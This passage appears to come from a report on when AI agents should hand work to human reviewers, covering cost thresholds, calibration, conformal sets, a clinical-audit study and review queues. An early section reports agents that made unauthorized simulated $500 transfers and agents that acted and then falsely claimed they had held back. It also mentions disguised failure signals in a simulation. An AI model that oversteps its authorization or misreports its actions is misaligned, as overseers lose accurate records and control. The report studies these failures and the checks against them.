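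Liu and colleagues compared what each agent did with what it wrote at the end. Across the runs where the agent should have stopped:

| Outcome | Share of runs | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and explained | 59.9% | None needed |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% | A rule that blocks the action until its conditions hold |
| Took no critical action but gave no clear refusal or question | 17.8% | A tag on every task that ends without the expected action |
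| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% | A comparison of the agent's message with its action log |

The last outcome is rare but the most serious, because the reviewer receives a false assurance. It occurred in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involve an action. Several models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers, in simulation, after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. A rule that keeps the payment tool locked until verification succeeds would have stopped these transfers regardless of the model's reasoning.

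Software generated the tasks and their environments, but three people checked 100 of the pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them well designed. Each model ran each task only once, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

### How often Claude Code asks

Unlike the benchmarks, records from real use can show how often agents stop when nobody has deliberately left a gap in the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. As tasks became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often, but Claude's questions increased faster.

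Anthropic uses "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. According to the body of the article, Claude asks for help more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the summary of findings, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, on the most complex tasks Claude asks for help more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Both statements can be true, but only the first compares Claude's behaviour on hard and easy tasks.

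The table lists the common reasons for Claude's pauses. The last column adds who would probably have to respond in a larger organization.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The person responsible for the design |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Someone who can run the test |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person who made the request |
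| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A system administrator |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | Someone with the authority to give it |

A developer working alone with Claude Code may fill all five roles, so the reason for a pause hardly affects who answers it. In an organization where different people fill these roles, each reason could become an exception tag that determines who receives the pause. Only about one pause in eight was about an unclear request, so a system that treats every pause as a request for clarification would send most of them to the wrong person.

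Anthropic interprets the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. A simpler explanation for at least part of the increase is that complex tasks contain more decisions, so an agent could ask more questions without being any better at choosing when to ask. Claude itself also classified the complexity of the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

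A pause doesn't show whether the agent needed to ask, so an operator could take a random sample of pauses and check how often the answer changed the work. Finding missed questions requires a separate sample of tasks in which the agent never asked. In Claude Code's records, the most common reason for human interruptions was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and Claude probably should have asked in some of those cases.

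The data cover late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. Auto mode replaces much of the manual approval, so today's rates of pausing and interrupting may be different.

### Complexity labels

How difficult a task is for the agent and how much effort it takes to review can be very different, so a complexity label should make clear which one it estimates. Renaming a function in 80 files is easy for a coding agent but tedious to check, while a one-line change to an access rule may be quick to read but hard to judge.

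People seem to be less involved in agents' work on complex tasks, so a manager could use a complexity label to set aside time for a proper review of the finished work when nobody has followed the steps. Among Anthropic's API customers, who build their own agents on its models, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Claude rated both complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring more of the complex tasks.

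Some code-review tools print an estimate of review effort beside each proposed change. An operator can test such a label against two outcomes, the time that reviewers spend and the defects they find. Suppose a team reviews 300 changes with these results:

| Label | Changes | Average review time | Changes with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 200 | 6 minutes | 16 (8%) |
| Medium effort | 70 | 15 minutes | 7 (10%) |
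| High effort | 30 | 40 minutes | 3 (10%) |

This label helps with planning. The 30 high-effort changes take 20 of the 57.5 hours of review, so a manager should spread them among reviewers. But the label hardly predicts defects. If the team stopped reviewing low-effort changes, it would save 20 hours but miss 16 of the 26 faulty changes.

The label should also outperform simpler measures, such as the number of changed lines. These might work just as well, since a plain step count sometimes outperformed an agent's stated confidence. Reviewers should not see the label during the test, because someone who expects a change to take 40 minutes may well spend longer on it. Reviewers may also find more defects because they looked for longer, so the team should also count faults that turn up after release.

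## Setting the threshold between acceptance and review

An exception tag can send a case to the right person, but most finished work comes with only a score, so the operator has to decide which outputs to accept without review. Operators usually set a threshold score, accept every output at or above it, and send the rest to a person. If they can put a price on an error and on a review, they can calculate the threshold from those two prices.

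### A rule based on costs

Suppose an output has probability $p$ of being right. A review costs $r$, an error that nobody catches costs $L$, and a reviewer who receives a wrong output fixes it with probability $f$. Without a review, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. A review prevents a share $f$ of that loss, so it is worth its price when

$$(1-p)\,f\,L > r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{r}{fL}$$

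If an uncaught error costs 100, a review costs 5 and reviewers fix 80% of the errors they receive, the confidence threshold is 1 − 5/80, or 93.75%. At 90% confidence, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8, which is more than it costs. At 95%, it prevents an expected loss of only 4, so the operator should accept the output.

Chatrath and colleagues trace the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in recognition systems. The simplest version assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and doesn't model what happens afterward. The fix rate $f$ accounts for reviewers who miss some errors.

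One agent may need different thresholds for different kinds of work. With the same reviewers, the threshold is 68.75% for work where an error costs 20 and about 99.4% where it costs 1,000. If an error costs less than 6.25, review is never worthwhile. A very high threshold also requires fine-grained confidence scores. If a model rounds its confidence to multiples of 5%, a 99.4% threshold would accept only the outputs it scores at 100%.

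Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do this to a share $h$ of the right outputs they see, the threshold becomes

$$p < \frac{f - r/L}{f + h}$$

The threshold in the first example drops from 93.75% to 91.5% when $h$ is 2%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the threshold for a case where a stronger model redoes the task and is right with probability $q$, whatever the first answer was. This means $f = q$ and $h = 1 - q$, which gives a threshold of $q - r/L$. If $q$ is 80%, the threshold is only 75%. The threshold can therefore be very different for a person who checks the agent's work than for one who redoes it from scratch, even if both correct 80% of wrong answers.

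### How overconfidence breaks the rule

The rule depends on the true probability that an output is right, but the operator has only an estimate. Suppose an agent assigns 95% confidence to each output in a group, but only 80% of them are right. The operator accepts them all because 95% is above the threshold of 93.75%. Reviewing each output would have cost 5 and prevented an expected loss of 0.2 × 80 = 16, so accepting without review leads to an average net loss of 11 per output, or 11,000 over 1,000 outputs.

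Underconfidence does much less harm here. An unnecessary review wastes at most the 5 units spent on it, while accepting an output that is certain to be wrong gives up 75.

Shaikh proves that this waste averages at most $L$ times the average gap between the estimated probability and the best estimate the available signals allow, provided the threshold is set where accepting and handing over cost the same. If reviewers fix only a share $f$ of errors, the same argument gives a limit of $fL$ times the average gap. In the example, that limit is 80 × 0.15 = 12, close to the actual waste of 11.

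The gap can be large even when ECE is low, because ECE averages over outputs with the same score. Suppose half of the outputs marked 90% belong to an easy type that is right 99% of the time, and half to a hard type that is right 81% of the time. The ECE is zero, but the rule sends them all to a reviewer, and each review of an easy case wastes 4.2. The Brier score also improves when a signal separates easy cases from hard ones, so Shaikh recommends using it as the target and ECE as an alarm.

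Overconfidence can also make the review rate misleading. In a simulation, Shaikh had a weaker model hand uncertain tasks to a stronger one, then made some of the weaker model's failed attempts produce the same signals as successful ones. With 30% of failures disguised, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. An operator who watched only the review rate might have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

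An operator with a record of outcomes can instead set the threshold from observed error rates. In the first example, reviewers should see outputs from every score band in which more than 5/80, or 6.25%, of past outputs were wrong.

### Learning when the reviewer will do better

Using a single fix rate assumes that reviewers are equally good at correcting every kind of error, which Shaikh's test with two coding models gives reason to doubt. The smaller model failed 97 of 257 programming tasks. The larger one solved 54 of those but failed the other 43, so handing over those 43 gained nothing, however well the smaller model detected its own failures. People are likely to share some of an agent's difficulties too, for example when a medical record is ambiguous.

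*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that model the reviewer's errors as well as the machine's. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, describe its two parts as a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to an expert. Let $m(x)$ be the chance that the machine is right on case $x$, and $e(x)$ the chance that the expert is. If a wrong answer costs $L$ whoever gives it, the system should defer when

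$$e(x) - m(x) > \frac{r}{L}$$

Suppose $r/L$ is 0.05 and an agent has an 85% chance of being right on each of two audits. On the first, the available clinician has a 95% chance of being right, so review is worthwhile. On the second, which involves a rare kidney disease, the clinician has only a 70% chance. A threshold based on the agent's confidence would send both audits to review or neither. It would be better to find a specialist for the second audit, because sending it to this clinician would lower its chance of being correct.

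Developers often train the classifier and the rejector together, which lets the classifier concentrate on cases that people find difficult. A customer of a closed model can't retrain it, but can fit a separate model to predict when reviewers will be right. This requires records of reviewers' answers and the correct answers, including for cases the agent would normally handle alone. Random audits can supply these records. They are best collected under the same conditions as real reviews, because seeing the agent's answer may change a reviewer's decision.

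### Conformal methods and their guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It can use any score that ranks the possible answers, even an uncalibrated one.

In the version that Zeng and colleagues use, the operator starts with $n$ past cases with known answers that played no part in training. For each one, the operator records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses, the cutoff is the score at position

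$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose own score is at or below the cutoff.

For example, with 99 past audits and $\alpha = 10\%$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 15%. For a new audit with 70% for "yes", 20% for "lack of data", 6% for "no" and 4% for "medically ambiguous", the set contains "yes" and "lack of data". The operator can accept audits with only one verdict in the set and send the others to a clinician, who can see which verdicts remain plausible. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work that used such sets to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

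The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from one population. This holds even with a small sample or a poor model. But exchangeability fails when a hospital begins to treat infants, and it can fail when the mix of patients changes gradually.

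The guarantee also applies to all cases together, but an operator who accepts single-answer sets cares about the error rate among those sets. Suppose that out of 1,000 audits, 600 produce sets with one verdict and 100 produce sets that miss the correct verdict, as the guarantee allows. If all 100 misses are among those 600, about 17% of the accepted audits are wrong, even though coverage is exactly 90%. Related methods aim to control the error rate among accepted outputs directly, so they suit this purpose better.

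Zeng and colleagues tested prediction sets on choices that a scientific agent might face, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or what to do next. Their small model (0.6 billion parameters) chose the right option in 89.4% of 500 test cases. Its sets contained the right option in 97.1% of cases and averaged 1.5 options. The test cases came from a research field absent from the calibration data, so the formal guarantee did not apply, but coverage stayed high. Fixed rules generated the cases and answers in every field, which probably made it easier to transfer to a new field than it would be in ordinary work.

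A comparison model that could not see the state of the research project was right only 27.8% of the time, yet its prediction sets had similar coverage. The sets were much larger, with about 3.6 members for questions that averaged 3.7 options, so they achieved that coverage by including nearly every option. When the signal is weak, a conformal method can still meet its coverage guarantee, but it sends most cases to review.

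### READY: choosing a threshold for clinical audits

An organization that can't put a price on an error may still be able to say how often the finished work must be right. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in September 2026, starts from such a target and looks for the threshold that meets it with the least review. If $c$ is coverage, $a$ is the accuracy of the accepted outputs and $a_h$ is the accuracy of cases after review, the reliability of the whole process is

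$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Chatrath and colleagues applied it to the 750 clinical audits and 16 agent systems described at the start, using each system's stated confidence as the only signal. No clinician reviewed the cases, so they assumed an $a_h$ of 90%.

The researchers chose each threshold on 375 of the audits and tested it on the other 375. Because a threshold could do well on the first half by luck, they required its estimated reliability on that half to be 5 percentage points above the target, or 81% for a target of 76%. On the second half, they calculated a lower 95% confidence bound on reliability, a cautious estimate that allows for the limited sample. A system qualified only if that bound was at least 76%.

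The opening example compared Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4, which were about equally accurate without review. Putting their results on the second half into the formula gives:

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy of accepted audits | about 84% | about 78% |
| Share reviewed | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Assumed accuracy after review | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
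| Lower confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |

Sonnet 5 therefore had more reliable results with less review. Both systems exceeded the target, so the cautious procedure that set their review rates at 29.6% and 39.2% may have chosen more review than necessary. At an equal estimated reliability of 85%, the difference is larger, with Sonnet 5 needing 29.6% review and GPT-5.4 needing 59.2%. These last two figures are less certain because the thresholds were chosen and measured on the same half of the data.

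#### How much depends on the assumed reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values for the accuracy of review. The table gives the share of audits that each system sent to a clinician at the 76% target.

| Assumed accuracy after review | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 27.2 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 20.3 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
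| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 1.6 |

The advantage of Sonnet 5's scores almost disappears with perfect reviewers and nearly triples with weaker ones. The results in the first and last rows differ widely even though they come from the same agent outputs. An organization that wants to use such figures should measure its own reviewers' performance before comparing systems.

Assuming that reviewers are 90% accurate at every threshold also limits the whole process to 90% accuracy, because the accepted audits in this study were always less accurate than that. A constant rate is doubtful, because a threshold sends reviewers the cases that the agent found hardest, and people may do worse on those than on an average case. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate may change with the threshold.

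#### Coarse scores and the held-out test

A threshold can only separate outputs that have different scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five different confidence values, and its AUROC of 0.563 was the lowest of the 16 systems (the highest was 0.711). On the first half of the audits, no threshold short of full review reached the required 81%, so the procedure sent every audit to a clinician. The system then qualified with a reliability of exactly 90%, because that was the accuracy assumed for the reviewers.

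This was partly bad luck. At a lower target of 71%, the procedure chose a threshold that sent 33.6% of the same system's audits to review, and its lower bound on the second half was 80.8%. That threshold would have passed the test for 76% if it had qualified on the first half. An operator couldn't have known this without looking at the test data, but it suggests that results for systems with few score values can depend on the particular sample.

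Coarse scores can also increase the amount of review needed, even when a model ranks its answers well. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but needed 61.9% review at the 76% target, while MiniMax-M3, with the same accuracy in the first half, needed 33.9%. Qwen's next available threshold was far stricter than necessary and raised its estimated reliability to 87.4%. At the 71% target, Qwen needed only 22.7% review, while MiniMax still needed 33.9%. Comparing models at several targets is therefore more informative than comparing them at one.

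GLM-5.2 was the only system that failed the held-out test at the 76% target. Its threshold sent 10.9% of audits to review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen too few of the cases. Its accuracy without review was 75.7% on the first half of the audits and about 71% on the second, so the first half gave too high an estimate of its performance. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would have needed a stricter threshold that sent 32.0% of audits to review.

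Across the whole study, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the 5-point margin passed the held-out test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. An operator who picks the threshold that just meets the target on past data can expect it to fall short on new data about half the time.

#### Information that the confidence score left out

The systems' confidence differed too little between types of verdict to reflect the difference in accuracy. On the second half of the audits, "yes" verdicts averaged 89% confidence and were right 86% of the time, while "lack of data" verdicts averaged 84% confidence and were right only 54% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applied the confidence threshold to the rest. On average, 48.9% of audits needed review under this rule, compared with 53.0% without it, although they had expected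 the rule to waste reviews.

They prefer the plain confidence rule because it doesn't depend on "indeterminate" verdicts staying unreliable, but they agree that using both the verdict and the confidence score would work better than using either alone. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each type of verdict looks like a simple improvement for an operator with enough records.

The amount of review required also depends on how success is defined. When a correct verdict reached by a prohibited shortcut counted as a failure, the required review rate was 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, a gap of about 5 points instead of 10. For both Gemini Flash models, the rate rose from roughly 38% to 100%.

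### Stable decisions in credit assessment

Measuring whether a threshold catches errors requires correct answers, which are slow to collect in lending because a loan may take years to go bad. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* avoids the problem by measuring stability, or how consistent decisions remain when applications are altered. The researchers ran a language model on 300 synthetic credit applications, altered them in four ways, from weak to adversarial, and used the model's self-reported uncertainty to choose cases for human review. Decisions flipped 69% less often than with simple heuristic rules at a similar review rate.

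The researchers state that they aimed for a controllable handoff to people. They did not use correct answers or aim for calibration. The result is useful for a lender who wants similar applications to receive similar treatment. It does not show that the reviewed cases were the ones the system had decided incorrectly, since a system that refused every applicant would never flip, even when refusal was the wrong decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) found no detectable correlation between how consistently financial agents repeated their decisions and how accurate those decisions were, in more than 4,700 runs with seven models.

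Some flips are correct. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that a small numerical change can alter the action at a policy boundary. If a lender requires a minimum income of 30,000, changing an applicant's income from 30,100 to 29,900 should change the decision. A lender who uses flip rates to set a threshold should therefore count only flips caused by changes that should make no difference, such as a reworded job title, and still check a sample of decisions against outcomes.

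### Unequal review across languages

A single threshold can send one group's cases to review far more often than another's. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. A small model answered first, and a larger model from the same family then answered the questions on which the small one was least confident. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the small model's two most probable answers. When they ranked the questions from all four languages together by confidence, the share passed to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30.33 percentage points.

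When they gave every language the same quota, the difference disappeared with little loss of overall accuracy. Equal quotas don't guarantee equal accuracy, though, because the small model may make more errors in one language, or the larger model may correct fewer of them.

Under the cost rule, if an agent makes more errors in Bangla than in English, more of its Bangla work should go to a reviewer. A shared threshold becomes a problem when the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy in each language. If Bangla outputs marked 90% are right 75% of the time and English ones 95% of the time, a shared threshold lets through far more errors for Bangla speakers. If Bangla scores are too low instead, Bangla speakers wait longer for no benefit. An operator can compare error rates at the same score in each language and set separate thresholds where the rates differ.

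The type of task mattered too. Hossen and colleagues measured how well low confidence identified the errors that the larger model would correct, which is close to what the cost rule requires. The average AUROC was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension, and 0.510, almost chance, for questions of knowledge and reasoning. On the knowledge and reasoning questions, sending the least confident half to the larger model gave accuracies of 20% to 25%, while a perfect choice of questions would have given 33% to 36%, so selecting by confidence missed many correctable errors.

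These models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the second opinion came from another model. The size of the gaps may be quite different with a frontier agent and a human reviewer, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

### Escalating during a task

All of these thresholds apply to finished work. Shaikh's main subject is when a weaker model should hand a task to a stronger one before it has finished. The model's estimated chance of success, $B_t$, starts at its usual success rate $B_0$, and each step adds a signal $e_s$, such as how uncertain the model was about its next word. Labelled past attempts show how common each signal is in successes and failures, and Bayes' rule combines the evidence:

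$$\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \frac{B_0}{1-B_0} \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\Pr(e_s \mid \text{success})}{\Pr(e_s \mid \text{failure})}$$

For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time starts with odds of 1.5. A signal that is half as common in successes as in failures cuts the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance of success. A second such signal cuts the chance to 27%. The formula treats each signal as independent evidence, so if the second one repeats the first, 27% is too low.

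The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing the task. If $T-t$ steps remain and each costs $k$, the threshold is

$$q - \frac{r}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,k}{L}$$

where $r$ is now the cost of handing over. The last term makes an early handover more attractive because it saves the remaining steps. But the rule ignores a third option, which is to take one more step and decide then.

That option was valuable in Shaikh's simulation, where the weaker model solved 60% of tasks and the stronger one 90%. The simple threshold began at 82.8%, well above the starting estimate of 60%, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks after the first word. It reached 93.4% accuracy. The best policy, which Shaikh computed by working backwards from the last step, kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the end and then raised it to 75%. The threshold stayed low because another step cost so little that it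 usually made sense to wait for more evidence. This policy handed over only 40% of tasks, cost less, and reached 96.0% accuracy.

Shaikh then tried a simpler version on real programming tasks with two Qwen models, using one constant threshold instead of the computed schedule. To reach about 75% accuracy, this version generated 30% fewer tokens than a system that finished every attempt before deciding. On average, it handed tasks to the larger model when the smaller model was 29% of the way through, which avoided generating the rest of the failing attempts. The signal became more reliable as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end. The test was small, used only one pair of models, and counted tokens from the larger and smaller models equally.

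When the reviewer is a person, the value of waiting depends mostly on what the agent will do next. A reviewer who takes over a half-finished task must first understand it, and agents' early confidence was almost useless in the web research that Li and colleagues studied. An agent that only reads documents can usually finish before anyone decides whether to review its work. If its next step is to send a payment, waiting until after that step could be very expensive.

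### Why confidence is a poor guide to permission

*AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes two kinds of human review. In the *evaluator pattern*, such as checking a finished audit, the agent recommends something and the reviewer decides whether it is correct, so the agent's confidence is useful. In the *gate pattern*, such as approving a payment before it is made, the agent proposes a high-risk action and the reviewer decides whether to allow it. AWS argues that confidence is less useful in this case, because the agent would not have proposed the action if it had assessed it as wrong.

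Agents sometimes act despite a problem they have recognized, as the simulated transfers in the AgentAbstain tests showed. Low confidence is still a good reason to stop an action, but high confidence is a weak reason to allow one, because permission also depends on whether the agent has the authority, whether the action is reversible, and how much harm it could do.

The cost rule leads to the same conclusion when the stakes are high. If a wrong action costs 100,000, with a review cost of 5 and a fix rate of 80% as before, the threshold is 99.994%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's errors are that rare, an operator would need about 48,000 similar actions without an error. Few operators will have such a record, so most should review every action of this kind or block it by rule.

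AWS recommends basing gates on signals that don't come from the agent: checks against written policy, detection of unusual behaviour, and warnings that someone may have manipulated the request. A policy check can establish, for example, that users in one region may not perform a certain operation. According to AWS, actions that pass a formal policy check usually don't need human approval, unless the policy has known gaps or the action is hard enough to reverse that a second check is justified.

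## Ordering the review queue when reviewers are scarce

The cost threshold assumes that an operator can always buy another review at a fixed price. Most teams have a fixed number of reviewers, and reviewing every output below the threshold can take more hours than they have. Some outputs then wait a long time and others never get a careful look, so the order of the queue matters too.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of reviewers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times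 since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by roughly two thirds because the total volume was so much larger, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

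It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that undo earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organizations and warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews. It also reports that one company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

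He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. That requires a way to judge which reviews are most valuable.

### Benefit per minute of review

The obvious order puts the least confident outputs first. But an uncertain output may do little harm if it is wrong, may be hard for the reviewer to correct, or may take so long to check that several others go unread. The cost rule already includes the chance $p$ that the output is right, the chance $f$ that a reviewer fixes an error, and the loss $L$ from an error that nobody catches. When time is the scarce resource, the operator can divide the expected benefit by the review time $m$:

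$$\text{benefit per minute} = \frac{(1-p)\,f\,L}{m}$$

Suppose three outputs are waiting:

| Output | Chance of error | Chance of a fix | Loss | Review time | Expected benefit | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a long policy | 50% | 60% | 40 | 20 minutes | 12 | 0.6 |
| Payment to a supplier | 20% | 80% | 200 | 10 minutes | 32 | 3.2 |
| Change of delivery address | 10% | 80% | 100 | 2 minutes | 8 | 4.0 |

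Ranking by uncertainty puts the summary first and the address last, and ranking by benefit per minute reverses the order. A reviewer with 20 minutes who ranks by uncertainty spends all 20 on the summary and prevents an expected loss of 12. A reviewer who ranks by benefit per minute checks the address and then the payment, which takes 12 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 40.

The rule can fail when time is about to run out. With only 10 minutes left, the reviewer should check the payment, because checking the address first would leave too little time for the payment. This problem matters less when reviews are short compared with the working day.

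Like the cost rule, this ranking needs calibrated confidence scores. If the payment's true chance of error were 40% instead of 20%, its benefit per minute would double to 6.4 and it would go first. The other inputs can be fairly rough. An operator can estimate the loss from the amount of money involved, the review time from a tested complexity label, and the fix rate from past reviews of similar work.

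The ranking also replaces the fixed review cost in the cost rule. If reviewers have time only for outputs worth at least 2 units per minute, a minute of their time is worth about 2 units. That cutoff should rise when someone is on leave. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions that when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate a case.

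### What priority does to waiting times

Even when reviewers eventually check everything, moving one item forward delays others. Suppose one reviewer can check 10 items an hour on average, and 2 flagged and 7 unflagged items arrive each hour. The reviewer is busy 90% of the time, but a queue still forms because items sometimes arrive close together and some reviews take longer.

Queueing theory gives exact averages if arrivals are random and independent and review times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones. Let $\lambda$ be the number of arrivals per hour, $\mu$ the number of items the reviewer can handle per hour, and $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ the share of time the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer takes items in order of arrival, the mean wait before a review begins is

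$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{0.9}{10 - 9} = 0.9 \text{ hours, or 54 minutes}$$

Now suppose the reviewer always takes flagged items first, but finishes any review already under way. When a new item arrives, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, with an average of 6 minutes left on the current review. The expected delay from that review is therefore $W_0 = 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ minutes.

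A flagged item also waits for the flagged items ahead of it. The average number of those is their arrival rate multiplied by their mean wait, and each takes 6 minutes. Flagged items use $\rho_F = 2/10 = 0.2$ of the reviewer's time, so this adds 0.2 times their own mean wait:

$$W_F = W_0 + \rho_F W_F, \qquad W_F = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_F} = \frac{5.4}{0.8} = 6.75 \text{ minutes}$$

An unflagged item has to wait for everything ahead of it, and also for any flagged items that arrive in the meantime. Its mean wait is

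$$W_U = \frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_F)(1-\rho)} = \frac{5.4}{0.8 \times 0.1} = 67.5 \text{ minutes}$$

The average wait over all nine items is still (2 × 6.75 + 7 × 67.5) / 9 = 54 minutes. Reviewing flagged items first only shifts waiting from them to the unflagged items, without saving the reviewer any time.

Whether this helps depends on where the errors are. If a share $s$ of the faulty items carry a flag, the mean wait of a faulty item is

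$$6.75\,s + 67.5\,(1-s)$$

This is below 54 minutes only when $s$ is above 2/9, or 22%, the share of all items that carry a flag. Flags placed at random would catch 22% of faulty items on average and leave their mean wait unchanged. If the flags catch 60% of faulty items, the mean wait falls to 31 minutes. If they catch only 10%, it rises to 61 minutes, and the operator would do better to ignore the flags.

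Flagging more items weakens the benefit. If 5 of the 9 items arriving each hour are flagged, flagged items wait 10.8 minutes and unflagged ones wait 108. Flagging then helps only if more than 56% of the faulty items are flagged.

### Questions from several agents

A queue of questions from agents is more complicated, because an agent may find the answer elsewhere while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang modelled several agents that share one person. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or send a question. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. An agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds first.

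Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If the fact is in the records with probability $p$, and a search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work to do, and finds the person unavailable. Another search is worthwhile if

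$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's time for an answer, and $w$ is the cost of delaying the task by one period. A successful search saves both the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. In one of the paper's examples, $p$ is 60%, $\alpha$ and $a$ are 50%, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, and $c$ is 0.1, so a search needs at least a 3.3% chance of success. That chance starts at 30%, falls to 4.3% after four failures and is 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop after the fifth.

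An agent that asks often may be using the person's attention well, so an operator who judges agents by how rarely they ask can penalize the better choice. In another example, the best policy for an agent with no other work is to search first, and the person answers half the time. If the agent has one piece of other work, the best policy is to ask at once and do that work while it waits, and the person answers 75% of the time.

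#### Why one score per question is not enough

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed from each task alone always puts the right question first. Their example has three tasks, each missing one fact, and a person who is always available. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its missing fact is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can supply its fact. While the person answers one question, the other agents can search the records, and a single search settles whether the fact is there. The table gives the expected total cost.

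| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two tasks, the person should answer A first because it is the urgent one. With three, answering A first leaves both B and C waiting 90% of the time, because B's search will probably fail. Answering B first gives A's agent time to search, and it finds the fact three times out of four, which frees the person for C. Adding C therefore reverses the order of A and B, although neither has changed. Benefit per minute also scores one item at a time, so it is only an approximation when agents can answer some of their own questions.

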